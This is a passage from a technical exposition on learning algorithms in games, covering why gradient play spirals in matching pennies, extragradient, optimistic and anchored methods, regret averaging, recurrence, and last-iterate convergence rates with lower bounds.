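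Near the equilibrium the slope is finite, and a linear approximation shows that small deviations die out if η is below 2(n − 1)/(n²α²). With four firms and α = 1, the equilibrium is locally stable for steps below 0.375, and Cheung and colleagues' theorem applies to steps from 0.5625 upward. Both thresholds shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, as the limit did under linear demand. Cheung and colleagues expect smaller steps to be stable but consider them of little practical interest, since nobody can force thousands of independent producers to move slowly. They propose instead that firms invest in proportion to the revenue they last received. This rule converges to a market equilibrium in which firms ignore their own influence on prices. Under further conditions, that equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium when every firm is small.

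Full best replies can also fail to converge under isoelastic demand. Puu finds that, for identical firms, they are neutrally stable with four firms and unstable with five or more. With two firms, Cheung and colleagues find that they are stable only if the higher unit cost is less than about 5.83 times the lower.

The contraction proof applies again if every firm has a positive minimum output and a finite maximum. On that restricted set, F is Lipschitz and strongly monotone, so the iteration converges from any starting point if the step is small enough. But the Lipschitz constant L grows like the inverse square of the minimum output, so when the minimum is close to zero, the proof guarantees convergence only for very short steps.

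## Matching pennies: gradient steps spiral outward and a trial step corrects them

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 pays player 2 one unit, and if they differ, player 2 pays player 1 one unit. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half. Gradient play diverged in the Cournot market when the steps were too long, and shortening them fixed it, but in matching pennies it diverges however short the steps are. The game is monotone but not strongly monotone, and it is about the smallest game that needs a different algorithm.

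### Why every gradient step moves outward

Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1's expected cost is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which works out to (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Put x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. These numbers lie between −1 and 1 and measure how far each player leans towards heads. Player 1 now chooses x to make xy small, player 2 chooses y to make it large, and the equilibrium is the origin. The game operator is

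F(x, y) = (y, −x).

Matching pennies is the circling game from the first section, which is monotone with μ = 0. F turns every vector by a right angle without changing its length, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1. F is not cocoercive, because any change in the profile is at right angles to the resulting change in F.

Near the equilibrium the limits −1 and 1 play no part, and one round of gradient play takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The new squared distance from the origin is

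(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is more than 1 for every step size η. Each step is perpendicular to the line from the current point to the equilibrium, so it follows a tangent to the circle around the equilibrium and ends outside that circle. Shorter steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, one full turn takes about 628 rounds and increases the distance by about 3%.

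The players eventually reach the edge of the square, where projection keeps them inside but does not lead them back to the middle. With η = ½, players who start at (1, 0) go through (1, ½), (¾, 1), (¼, 1), (−¼, 1), (−¾, ⅞) and (−1, ½) to (−1, 0). They then follow the same path with the signs reversed and are back at (1, 0) after 14 rounds. The exploitability gap, |x| + |y|, never falls below 1. Korpelevich (1976), in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, notes that gradient steps of any fixed length never converge for bilinear costs of this kind, apart from degenerate cases.

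### The implicit step

Suppose each player could use the gradient at the profile where the players will arrive, instead of the one they are leaving:

x′ = x − ηy′ and y′ = y + ηx′.

This is the proximal point step. It is also known as an implicit step, because the unknowns appear on both sides. Solving for the old profile gives x = x′ + ηy′ and y = y′ − ηx′, which is a gradient step run backwards. Since a forward step stretches the distance, this one shrinks it, by the factor 1/√(1 + η²). Solving for the new profile gives

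x′ = (x − ηy)/(1 + η²) and y′ = (y + ηx)/(1 + η²).

So the implicit step is the gradient step followed by a contraction towards the equilibrium.

The same thing happens in every monotone game. Write z for a whole profile and z* for any equilibrium, and let z′ = Π(z − ηF(z′)). The rule for projections from the first section gives ⟨z − ηF(z′) − z′, z* − z′⟩ ≤ 0, and Minty's inequality gives ⟨F(z′), z* − z′⟩ ≤ 0. Together they imply ⟨z − z′, z* − z′⟩ ≤ 0. In the triangle with corners z, z′ and z*, the angle at z′ is therefore at least a right angle, and

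‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − ‖z − z′‖².

This argument requires no Lipschitz constant and holds for any step size. In matching pennies, a step of η = 10 reduces the distance to the equilibrium by about 90% in one round.

The difficulty is finding z′. It is the equilibrium of a modified game in which each player also incurs a penalty of ‖zᵢ′ − zᵢ‖²/(2η) for moving away from their current action. The penalty makes the modified game strongly monotone with constant 1/η, so gradient play can solve it, but the players would have to solve a new modified game in every round. In matching pennies this only requires solving two linear equations, though most games require much more computation.

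### Replacing the implicit step by a trial step

Korpelevich's extragradient method uses a guess for the unknown arrival point. The players take a trial gradient step, evaluate F there, and then make the real step from where they started:

w = Π(z − ηF(z)), then z⁺ = Π(z − ηF(w)).

In matching pennies the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx). The gradient there sends the players from (x, y) to

((1 − η²)x − ηy, (1 − η²)y + ηx),

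and the distance changes by the factor √((1 − η²)² + η²) = √(1 − η² + η⁴). This is below 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. At η = ½, a gradient step multiplies the distance by about 1.118, an implicit step by 0.894 and an extragradient step by 0.901.

The last two numbers are close because the extragradient step approximates the implicit step. The implicit step solves the equation z′ = z − ηF(z′), and a simple way to solve it is to substitute a guess for z′ into the right-hand side to get a better one. If the first guess is that the players stay at z, one substitution gives the gradient step and a second gives the extragradient step. Further substitutions would converge to the implicit step whenever ηL < 1, because each one multiplies the error by at most ηL.

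Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, analyse the method in this way. Let J be the matrix of F, so that F(z) = Jz. The implicit step multiplies z by

(I + ηJ)⁻¹ = I − ηJ + η²J² − η³J³ + …

Gradient play keeps the first two terms of this series, and the extragradient method also keeps the third. In matching pennies J is a quarter turn, so J² is a half turn and the third term, which gradient play omits, is −η²z, a pull straight towards the equilibrium. From (1, 0) with η = ½, the implicit step lands at (0.8, 0.4), the gradient step at (1, 0.5) and the extragradient step at (0.75, 0.5). Starting at distance d from the equilibrium, the gradient step lands η²d/√(1 + η²) from the implicit one and the extragradient step lands η³d/√(1 + η²) from it, so the extragradient method's relative advantage grows as the steps get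 smaller. Mokhtari and his co-authors show that, for any smooth cost function, the extragradient step differs from the implicit step by an error smaller than order η².

### Why the extragradient method converges

Korpelevich proved convergence for every variational inequality with a monotone, Lipschitz operator that has a solution. The central inequality is

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − (1 − η²L²)‖z − w‖².

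Each round lowers the squared distance to every solution by at least 1 − η²L² times the squared length of the trial step. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) gives a modern version of the proof in four steps.

Since z⁺ is the projection of z − ηF(w) and z* lies in X, the angle at z⁺ between these two points is at least a right angle. Writing that out as an inequality between squared distances gives

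‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − ‖z − z⁺‖² + 2η⟨F(w), z* − z⁺⟩.

We split z* − z⁺ into (z* − w) + (w − z⁺). By Minty's inequality, ⟨F(w), z* − w⟩ ≤ 0, so we can drop that term. This is the only step in the proof that uses monotonicity.

Next, expand ‖z − z⁺‖² around the trial point w and collect terms:

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − ‖z − w‖² − ‖w − z⁺‖² + 2⟨z − ηF(w) − w, z⁺ − w⟩.

If the last term contained F(z) in place of F(w), it would be at most zero, because w is the projection of z − ηF(z). The actual term exceeds this hypothetical one by at most 2η⟨F(z) − F(w), z⁺ − w⟩, which the Lipschitz condition bounds by 2ηL‖z − w‖‖z⁺ − w‖. Twice a product is at most the sum of the squares, so this bound is at most η²L²‖z − w‖² + ‖z⁺ − w‖². The terms in ‖z⁺ − w‖² cancel, which leaves Korpelevich's inequality.

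If η is below 1/L, the players' profile never moves farther from any equilibrium. Summing the inequality over all rounds shows that the squared lengths of the trial steps have a finite sum, so the trial steps shrink to zero. The length of the trial step is the residual of the projection map, which is zero only at an equilibrium. The profiles stay in a bounded region, so some subsequence of them converges, and its limit has zero residual, so it is an equilibrium. The inequality holds with this limit as z*, so the distance to it never rises. That distance also becomes arbitrarily small along the subsequence, so the whole sequence of profiles converges to this equilibrium without any averaging.

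In matching pennies, away from the limits, the length of the trial step is η times the distance to the equilibrium. Korpelevich's inequality then gives the factor 1 − η²(1 − η²) for the squared distance, which is exactly the factor computed above. So the estimate cannot be improved for monotone games in general. The best step size is η = 1/√2, which multiplies the distance by about 0.866 per iteration.

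The extra gradient is not always worth computing. Korpelevich points out that the method has no advantage for ordinary minimisation, since gradient steps already converge there, even with steps up to 2/L. The four-firm Cournot market has a potential, so this applies to it too. With the best extragradient step, 1/6, each round multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 0.86. Gradient play with its best step multiplies it by 0.67 and evaluates F half as often.

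Briceño-Arias and Combettes (2011), in *Monotone Operator Methods for Nash Equilibria in Non-Potential Games*, make the same distinction between two algorithms for games with many players. Their method with one gradient per round requires a cocoercive operator, while their method with two gradients requires only a monotone and Lipschitz one, but its steps must be half as long relative to the constants involved. After the trial step in the second method, the players add η(F(z) − F(w)) to w instead of projecting again. When no constraint binds, this is the same as Korpelevich's step.

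Korpelevich also applied the extragradient method to linear programs, including those that solve matrix games. If the program and its dual each have a unique solution, the variables that are zero in the solution reach zero after finitely many rounds and stay there. One can then find the remaining variables exactly by solving a system of linear equations.

### The optimistic method: one gradient per round

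For players who learn by playing, the trial step is awkward. To find out the gradient at w they have to play w, so each step of the method takes two rounds of play, and every second round is only a trial. Popov (1980), in *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points*, replaced the missing gradient with the one from the previous round. The players keep a base point zₖ and play wₖ:

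wₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ − ηF(wₖ)), then zₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ − ηF(wₖ₊₁)).

After playing wₖ and observing F(wₖ), the players can update the base point to zₖ and choose wₖ₊₁ without ever playing the base point. *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2022) notes that the method still projects twice per round, as the extragradient method does, but evaluates F only once. Each player needs only their own block of F. In matching pennies, player 1's block is y, so player 1 has to learn how far player 2 leans towards heads, or equivalently the average loss each side of the coin would have given.

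When no limit binds, the base points drop out of the formula:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η[F(wₖ) + (F(wₖ) − F(wₖ₋₁))].

The bracketed term estimates F(wₖ₊₁) by assuming that the gradient will change by the same amount in the next round as it did in the last. This method therefore also approximates the implicit step, and Mokhtari and colleagues show that its error is again smaller than order η². *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) uses the same comparison to analyse both methods in zero-sum games that are not strongly monotone.

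The next table gives the distance from the current profile to the equilibrium for four methods, each started at (0.3, 0) with η = ½. For the optimistic method, the current profile is the one the players play.

| Method | Gradients per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | 1 | 0.335 | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.916 |
| Proximal point | equations to solve | 0.268 | 0.240 | 0.172 | 0.098 |
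| Extragradient | 2 | 0.270 | 0.244 | 0.179 | 0.106 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.228 | 0.073 |

The optimistic method starts badly because it has no earlier gradient to compare with, so its first move is a plain gradient step. By round 10 it is ahead of the extragradient method, having computed about half as many gradients. But the ranking depends on the step size, and the proximal point method could take much longer steps.

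The convergence proof follows Korpelevich's, with the outdated gradient F(wₖ) in place of F(zₖ). The result, as Cai and colleagues derive it, is

‖zₖ₊₁ − z*‖² ≤ ‖zₖ − z*‖² − ‖zₖ − wₖ₊₁‖² + η²L²‖wₖ₊₁ − wₖ‖².

The last term is the price of the outdated gradient, and the proof has to show that the middle term pays for it. Both wₖ and zₖ are projections of steps from zₖ₋₁, one using F(wₖ₋₁) and the other F(wₖ), so they are at most ηL‖wₖ − wₖ₋₁‖ apart. Going from wₖ to wₖ₊₁ by way of zₖ then gives

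‖wₖ₊₁ − wₖ‖² ≤ 2η²L²‖wₖ − wₖ₋₁‖² + 2‖zₖ − wₖ₊₁‖².

When w₀ = z₀, summing this bound over all rounds shows that the total of the squared moves ‖wₖ₊₁ − wₖ‖² is at most 2/(1 − 2η²L²) times the total of ‖zₖ − wₖ₊₁‖². After multiplication by η²L², this upper limit is smaller than the total of ‖zₖ − wₖ₊₁‖² that offsets it exactly when 4η²L² < 1. So for η < 1/(2L) both totals are finite, and the moves shrink to zero. Any limit point of the base points is then an equilibrium. The squared distance to that equilibrium can still rise in some rounds, but the rises have a finite sum, so the whole sequence converges.

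The method's safe range of step sizes is half that of the extragradient method. In matching pennies the bound is ½, the largest step in the table, but the method converges in this game for steps up to 1/√3, or about 0.577.

Popov's method has several names. The word "optimistic" came later, from Rakhlin and Sridharan's work on online learning. *On the Convergence of Single-Call Stochastic Extra-Gradient Methods* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2019) compares Popov's method with two related methods. One projects only once per round and then corrects the result by the difference of two gradients. The other evaluates F at 2zₖ − zₖ₋₁, the point the players would reach by repeating their last move. With the same start and the same fixed step, all three methods coincide if there are no constraints, but they differ once projections take effect.

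### The older remedy: averaging and regret

Long before these methods, game theorists dealt with the spiral by averaging the strategies played. Their argument uses regret, which after T rounds is a player's average loss minus the average loss they would have had with the best single strategy in hindsight, against the same moves by the opponent.

In a two-player zero-sum game, let Φ(x, y) be what player 1 pays player 2, and suppose that it is linear in each player's mixed strategy. Let A be the average payment over T rounds and let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies. By linearity, the average cost of a fixed strategy x against player 2's moves is Φ(x, ȳ). So player 1's regret is A − min Φ(x, ȳ), with the minimum over x, and player 2's regret is max Φ(x̄, y) − A, with the maximum over y. Add the two, and A cancels:

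regret of player 1 + regret of player 2 = max Φ(x̄, y) − min Φ(x, ȳ).

The right-hand side is the exploitability gap of the average profile. If both regrets go to zero, the average profile approaches equilibrium, whatever the players do from round to round. In the 14-round cycle in matching pennies, for example, the gap of the current profile is never below 1, but the average over a full cycle is exactly the equilibrium because every profile has its mirror image seven rounds later.

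Multiplicative weights is a standard way to keep regret low. Each action starts with weight 1. After every round, the player multiplies each action's weight by e^(−ηc), where c is the cost the action would have had in that round, and then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. Actions with higher total cost become less likely than the others, but every action keeps a positive probability.

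The total weight shows why this works. Suppose there are n actions with costs between −1 and 1. In a round where the player's expected cost is m, the total weight falls at least by the factor e^(−ηm + η²/2), by a standard bound on exponential averages known as Hoeffding's lemma. After T rounds the total is therefore at most n·e^(−ηC + η²T/2), where C is the sum of the player's expected costs. It is also at least the weight of the best action, e^(−ηB), where B is that action's total cost. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

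(C − B)/T ≤ (ln n)/(ηT) + η/2.

The left-hand side is the regret, and the bound holds against any opponent. A player who knows T can choose η = √(2 ln n/T), which keeps the regret at or below √(2 ln n/T). In matching pennies, the gap of the average profile is then below 0.024 after 10,000 rounds.

Cai and colleagues note that the optimistic method, unlike the extragradient method, also guarantees low regret. They add that averaging may fail in training generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces data and another tries to tell them from real data. This game is usually not convex in each player's own parameters, so the guarantee for averages does not apply.

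### Play that keeps coming back

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) examines what players do while their averages converge, for a family of rules called follow the regularised leader. Each player adds up the payoffs that each action would have earned so far, then plays the mixed strategy that maximises this cumulative payoff minus a convex penalty. The penalty keeps the player from jumping to whichever action is currently ahead. With an entropy penalty the rule is multiplicative weights, and with a quadratic penalty it projects the cumulative payoffs onto the simplex. Players adjust in continuous time, where the regret of these rules falls at least as fast as 1/t.

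In matching pennies with entropy penalties, the equations of motion are

dx/dt = −(1 − x²)y and dy/dt = (1 − y²)x.

The product (1 − x²)(1 − y²) is constant along any solution, because the logarithm of its first factor changes at the rate 2xy and the logarithm of its second at the rate −2xy. Play therefore follows a closed curve in the square around the equilibrium and never converges to it, however fast the regret falls. The curve is nearly a circle close to the equilibrium and nearly a square close to the edge.

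The recurrence theorem extends this to larger games. It applies to any finite two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions with positive probability. The players may use different penalties, but each penalty must be continuous, strictly convex, and smooth inside each face of the simplex. Then, for all starting points except a set of zero volume, play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. With more than two actions per player, the path need not form a closed loop as it does in matching pennies.

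The proof works with the differences between the cumulative payoffs of a player's actions, since these determine the player's strategy. The payoff of each action depends only on the opponent's strategy, so the flow of these differences has zero divergence and preserves volume. A set of starting points with positive volume therefore cannot shrink onto an equilibrium, though its shape can change. A conserved quantity, which for matching pennies amounts to the product above, keeps the differences bounded. Poincaré proved in 1890 that when a flow preserves volume and its paths stay bounded, almost every path returns near its start infinitely often.

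Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if no equilibrium uses all the actions and the penalties are strongly convex, the probabilities of the actions that no equilibrium uses go to zero. Play approaches the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all the equilibria and keeps moving within it. Play converges only if that face is a single point, which means that the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure.

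When multiplicative weights runs in separate rounds with a fixed η, rather than in continuous time, the product (1 − x²)(1 − y²) falls in every round unless the players are exactly at equilibrium. If we plot the logarithms of the two players' odds, each round moves the point along a tangent to a closed convex curve and ends outside it, just as a gradient step leaves its circle. The players' strategies therefore drift towards the edge of the square. A smaller η slows the drift, and the average strategies still come close to equilibrium, as the regret bound guarantees.

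The recurrence theorem also holds for networks of more than two players, where each player plays a separate constant-sum game against each neighbour and uses the same mixed strategy in every game. The network must have an equilibrium that uses every action. In a three-player version of matching pennies, Mertikopoulos and colleagues plot paths that wind round a line of equilibria without reaching it.

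## How many steps a zero-sum game takes: two hard instances

The extragradient and optimistic methods converge in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium, but the proofs in the previous section don't show how fast. In matching pennies, the extragradient method reduced the distance to the equilibrium by about 10% per round. Gradient methods are far slower when a game's stakes differ widely in size, and multiplicative weights is far slower in a 2×2 game whose equilibrium lies close to the edge of the strategy space.

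### Matching pennies for several stakes at once

Suppose two players play n copies of matching pennies at the same time. Player 1 pays

σ₁x₁y₁ + … + σₙxₙyₙ,

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the players' leanings in copy j and σⱼ is its stake. Any cost of the form xᵀMy turns into such a sum after a rotation of each player's coordinates, and the stakes are then the singular values of the matrix M. We leave limits on the strategies aside for now. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest stake.

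Each copy behaves like ordinary matching pennies with step ησⱼ in place of η. An extragradient round turns the pair (xⱼ, yⱼ) by an angle of about ησⱼ and multiplies its distance from the origin by √(1 − η²σⱼ² + η⁴σⱼ⁴), which for small stakes is about 1 − η²σⱼ²/2. The gradient in a copy is the stake times the distance, so a copy that starts at distance 1 has, after T rounds, a gradient of length about

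σⱼ e^(−Tη²σⱼ²/2).

The expression is small when the stake is large, because the exponential factor is tiny, and when the stake is very small, because the players have little to gain. It is largest at σⱼ = 1/(η√T), where it equals about 0.61/(η√T). If one of the copies has roughly this stake, the gradient at the last iterate is still of order 1/√T.

The average iterate does much better. Every round turns and shrinks a copy by the same amount, so the sum of its first T profiles is a geometric series, whose length is at most 2/(ησⱼ) times the starting distance, however large T is. Dividing by T and multiplying by the stake gives a bound of 2/(ηT), which does not depend on the stake. The two rates differ because the pair needs only about 1/(ησⱼ) rounds to turn by one radian but about 1/(ησⱼ)² rounds to come noticeably closer to the equilibrium, and averaging works once the pair has gone round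 a few times. With a stake of 0.01 and η = ½, the pair circles the equilibrium about 32 times in 40,000 rounds and is still at 61% of its starting distance, while the average is within half a percent of that distance.

The next table gives the length of F for a game with stakes 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, when η = ½ and every copy starts at distance 1.

| Rounds | At the last iterate | At the average iterate |
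|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0089 | 0.00036 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00088 | 0.0000050 |

When the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, the gradient at the last iterate falls tenfold and the gradient at the average falls roughly a hundredfold. This pattern ends at about four million rounds, when the copy with the smallest stake starts to shrink noticeably. After that, the last iterate converges geometrically.

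### Which methods the lower bound covers

Other gradient methods run into the same difficulty. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) studies methods for bilinear games that apply the same linear rule in every round, evaluate F at most k times per round, and converge to the equilibrium. For any such method and any T, it constructs a game with Lipschitz constant L and starting distance D in which the exploitability gap of the last iterate after T rounds is at least LD²/(k√(20T)). The gap counts only deviations to strategies within distance D of the equilibrium, since it would be infinite without limits on the strategies.

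The proof depends on how one round changes a copy with a very small stake ν. To first order in ν, the round only rotates the pair, because the gradient is perpendicular to the pair's position, so the distance shrinks only at order ν². A round with k evaluations is a polynomial of degree k in the stake. If this polynomial never increases the distance for any stake up to L, it can reduce the distance for a copy with stake ν by a fraction of at most about k²ν²/L². A copy with stake L/(k√T) therefore keeps a fixed share of its distance through all T rounds.

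The bound applies to methods with several trial steps per round and to methods that cycle through a fixed list of step sizes. Golowich and colleagues show separately that decaying step sizes don't help the extragradient method either. The bound doesn't apply to averaging, because the weight of each new profile depends on the round number, so the rule changes between rounds.

### The matching upper bound and the tangent residual

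The proof that the last iterate is never slower than order 1/√T starts from Korpelevich's inequality, which implies that the squared lengths of the first T trial steps add up to at most D²/(1 − η²L²). At least one of these steps is then no longer than D/√(T(1 − η²L²)). Without constraints, a trial step has length η‖F(z)‖, so ‖F‖ is small at that round. If ‖F‖ never rises from one round to the next, it is at least as small at round T.

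Golowich and colleagues proved that ‖F‖ can rise only slightly if the derivative of F is also Lipschitz. Gorbunov and co-authors removed this assumption in 2021, though Golowich and colleagues had thought it necessary. The argument fails with constraints because F need not be zero at an equilibrium. In the small game on [0, 1] from the first section, F equals (−1, 0) at the equilibrium (1, 1). The residual of the projection map is zero at an equilibrium, but Cai and colleagues found in 2022 that both the residual and the exploitability gap can rise between rounds, even in bilinear games.

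They use another measure, the tangent residual. At a profile x, let N(x) be the set of outward directions, meaning all n with ⟨n, y − x⟩ ≤ 0 for every y in X. The tangent residual is

r(x) = the smallest value of ‖F(x) + n‖ over n in N(x).

It is the length of the part of −F(x) that the boundary does not block. At (1, 1) in the small game, n = (1, 0) cancels F completely, so r is zero. In the interior r is simply ‖F‖. A small tangent residual also bounds what the players can gain, because for the best n and any y in X,

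⟨F(x), x − y⟩ ≤ ⟨F(x) + n, x − y⟩ ≤ r(x)‖x − y‖.

Cai and his co-authors prove that an extragradient round never increases the tangent residual r, which gives the rate 1/√T for every monotone Lipschitz game under any convex constraints. They found their first proof by using a computer search to write the decrease in r² as a sum of squares. The resulting polynomial identity had degree 8 and 27 variables, and they later simplified it. For the optimistic method the tangent residual can rise, but the same kind of search produced a correction term, and the corrected quantity decreases.

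### Anchoring: a last iterate of order 1/T

A different change to the rule brings the last iterate down to order 1/T. Benjamin Halpern proposed in 1967 to pull each new point back towards the start, with a force that fades over time. Let P(z) be the implicit step from the previous section. The players compute

wₜ = P(zₜ), then zₜ₊₁ = (z₀ + (t + 1)wₜ)/(t + 2).

In the bilinear game without constraints, P is linear, so unrolling the formula shows that zₜ is the average of the first t + 1 profiles that implicit steps would visit without the pull. In this game, anchoring therefore gives the players' actual profile the benefit of averaging.

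For general monotone games the proof takes a few lines. Let vₜ = (zₜ − wₜ)/η, which is F(wₜ) plus an outward direction at wₜ, so ‖vₜ‖ is at least the tangent residual. Monotonicity gives ⟨vₜ − vₜ₋₁, wₜ − wₜ₋₁⟩ ≥ 0. Multiply this by t(t + 1), substitute the formula for zₜ, and bound the product of vₜ and vₜ₋₁ by half the sum of their squares. The result is that the quantity

½η(t + 1)²‖vₜ‖² + (t + 1)⟨vₜ, wₜ − z₀⟩

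never rises. It starts at −½η‖v₀‖², so it is never positive, and therefore ½η(t + 1)‖vₜ‖² ≤ ⟨vₜ, z₀ − wₜ⟩. By Minty's inequality the right-hand side is at most ⟨vₜ, z₀ − z*⟩, which is at most D‖vₜ‖. Hence

‖vₜ‖ ≤ 2D/(η(t + 1)).

The implicit step takes a lot of computation, but the players can replace it with an extragradient step if they add the pull towards the start to both the trial step and the real step. Yoon and Ryu analysed this method in 2021 for games without constraints and proved that no method using only values of F can improve on the order 1/T. Later versions handle constraints and need only one gradient per round.

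Such lower bounds apply only when the game has at least about as many dimensions as the method takes rounds. In a matrix game with d actions per player, the players could play their pure actions one by one, and after d rounds their payoff vectors would contain the whole matrix.

The pull towards the starting point slows convergence in easy games. In matching pennies with η = ½, the extragradient method reduces the distance to the equilibrium to 0.003% of its starting value in 100 rounds. With anchoring and implicit steps, the distance is still about 2% of its starting value, because the starting point keeps a weight of about 1/T.

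### When the algorithm also sees derivatives

In a game with curved costs, an algorithm can use the Jacobian of F and higher derivatives. Suppose each query returns F and its first p − 1 derivatives, and the last of these is Lipschitz. In 2012 Monteiro and Svaiter reached the rate T^(−1.5) with the Jacobian (p = 2). A 2025 paper by Chen and co-authors improved this to about T^(−1.75) for zero-sum games. Their later lower bound left open whether T^(−2.5) was possible.

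Two groups settled the question in September 2026. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal High-Order Methods for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, give a method whose tangent residual falls like

T^(−(3p − 1)/2),

which is T^(−2.5) for p = 2 and T^(−4) for p = 3. For p = 1 the formula gives the familiar 1/T. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Higher-Order Oracle Complexity for Smooth Monotone Variational Inequalities*, independently reached the same rate up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can beat it in sufficiently many dimensions, even if it chooses its queries adaptively and randomises.

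Both methods are forms of anchoring. The error bound 2D/(η(t + 1)) shrinks as the step size η grows, so Zhang and Chen's group lets η grow with t, like t^1.5 when p = 2. Large implicit steps are hard to solve, so the solver needs a good first guess. To get one, Zhang and Chen's group takes a projected gradient step with the previous round's gradient, much as Popov's method does, while Zhang and Wu's group extrapolates from the last two solutions.

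The first group derived its method in conversations with ChatGPT 6 Astra, and an automated research system running on GPT-5.6 Sol carried out nearly all of the second group's project.

The rates count queries, and each query leads to a subproblem that takes about as much computation as a matrix inversion when p = 2, and more for higher p. The extra derivatives don't help in matrix games, because F is linear and the local model the algorithm must solve at each step is therefore the game itself with a penalty added.

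### A 2×2 game with its equilibrium near the edge

Players with many actions often prefer multiplicative weights to gradient steps, because its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. Its optimistic version counts the latest costs twice and takes back the extra count in the next round. If A is the matrix of player 1's costs and p and q are the two players' mixed strategies, player 1's rule is

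pₜ(i) ∝ pₜ₋₁(i) · exp(−η[2(Aqₜ₋₁)(i) − (Aqₜ₋₂)(i)]),

and player 2 uses the same rule with payoffs in place of costs. The average iterate comes within order (log d)/T of equilibrium. The last iterate converges too if the equilibrium is unique and the step is small, but it can take extremely long.

Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove this with a family of games in which player 1 pays

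| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability of row 1 and y the probability of column 1. Row 1 is better for player 1 when y is below 1/(2(1 + δ)), and column 1 is better for player 2 when x is above 1/(1 + δ). At equilibrium, x and y equal these thresholds. With δ = 1/9, player 1 plays row 1 with probability 0.9 and row 2 with probability 0.1. As δ shrinks, player 1's equilibrium strategy approaches the edge of the strategy space where row 2 has probability zero.

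With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, suppose both players start at one half. Column 2 is much better at first, so y falls to about 0.07 while x rises towards 1. Once x is close to 1, column 1 becomes better, but only by δ per round, so its odds take about 2,500 rounds to recover. For almost all of that time row 1 has a lower loss than row 2, and player 1's rule adds up the difference. When y reaches its equilibrium value, the odds in favour of row 1 are about e⁷⁰ to 1.

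From here on, row 2 has the lower loss, but player 1 cannot switch to it until row 1's accumulated advantage is gone. Until then y keeps rising, to about 0.92, where the exploitability gap is 0.43. Then x falls and another, slightly smaller cycle begins. (These figures come from the closed curve of continuous-time multiplicative weights and ignore the optimistic correction, which has little effect this close to the boundary.) Cai and co-authors simulated the actual method with δ = 0.01 and needed 1,000 digits of precision, because x came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1.

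They prove that for every sufficiently small δ, the gap is still above a fixed constant after 1/δ rounds. So for any T, however large, some 2×2 game with costs between 0 and 1 has a large gap at round T. No function f(T) that falls to zero can therefore bound the last iterate's gap after T rounds in all of these games, even though play converges in each one.

The optimistic gradient method passes through the same region without overshooting. It also moves quickly to the edge x = 1 and then drifts slowly along it. But it projects in every round and carries forward only the projected strategy, so it does not accumulate any further advantage of row 1. As soon as row 2 has the lower loss, x starts to fall. The difference comes from the memory rather than the exponential formula. Cai and co-authors prove the same slow convergence for a rule that sums all past losses and then applies a quadratic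 penalty, even though this rule is otherwise very close to the optimistic gradient method.

### Why the correction fades near the edge

*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains the slowness through the geometry of the accumulated payoffs. It compares two 2×2 games, one with an equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) and the other at (0.9, 0.1), running each for 1,500 rounds with η = 0.2. The algorithm converges much more slowly in the second game.

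They measure progress by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium strategies p* and q*,

Σ p*(i) ln(p*(i)/p(i)) + Σ q*(j) ln(q*(j)/q(j)).

Up to a constant, this is a convex function of the accumulated payoffs, called the energy. Plain multiplicative weights raises the energy slightly in every round. The optimistic correction, which depends on how much the costs changed since the last round, more than offsets this increase. For a player who chooses between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the energy's curvature in the difference of accumulated payoffs is p(1 − p), which is ¼ at p = ½ and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. Where the curvature is almost zero, even a large change in accumulated payoffs barely moves the player's strategy. The opponent's costs then hardly change from round to round, so the correction is tiny and the energy hardly falls.

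How close to the edge play can come depends on the smallest equilibrium probability, which we again call δ. The divergence contains the term δ ln(1/p) for the rarest action. Since the divergence starts at a moderate value and does not grow, p can fall as low as e^(−c/δ) for some constant c, but no lower. The curvature can fall to the same order, and this exponential appears in the rate. For games with a unique equilibrium that uses every action, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the divergence after T rounds is at most of order

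exp(−e^(−1/δ)T),

where they omit constants inside the exponents. An earlier bound by Wei and co-authors had an additional factor of e^(1/δ) in front. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on δ is real.

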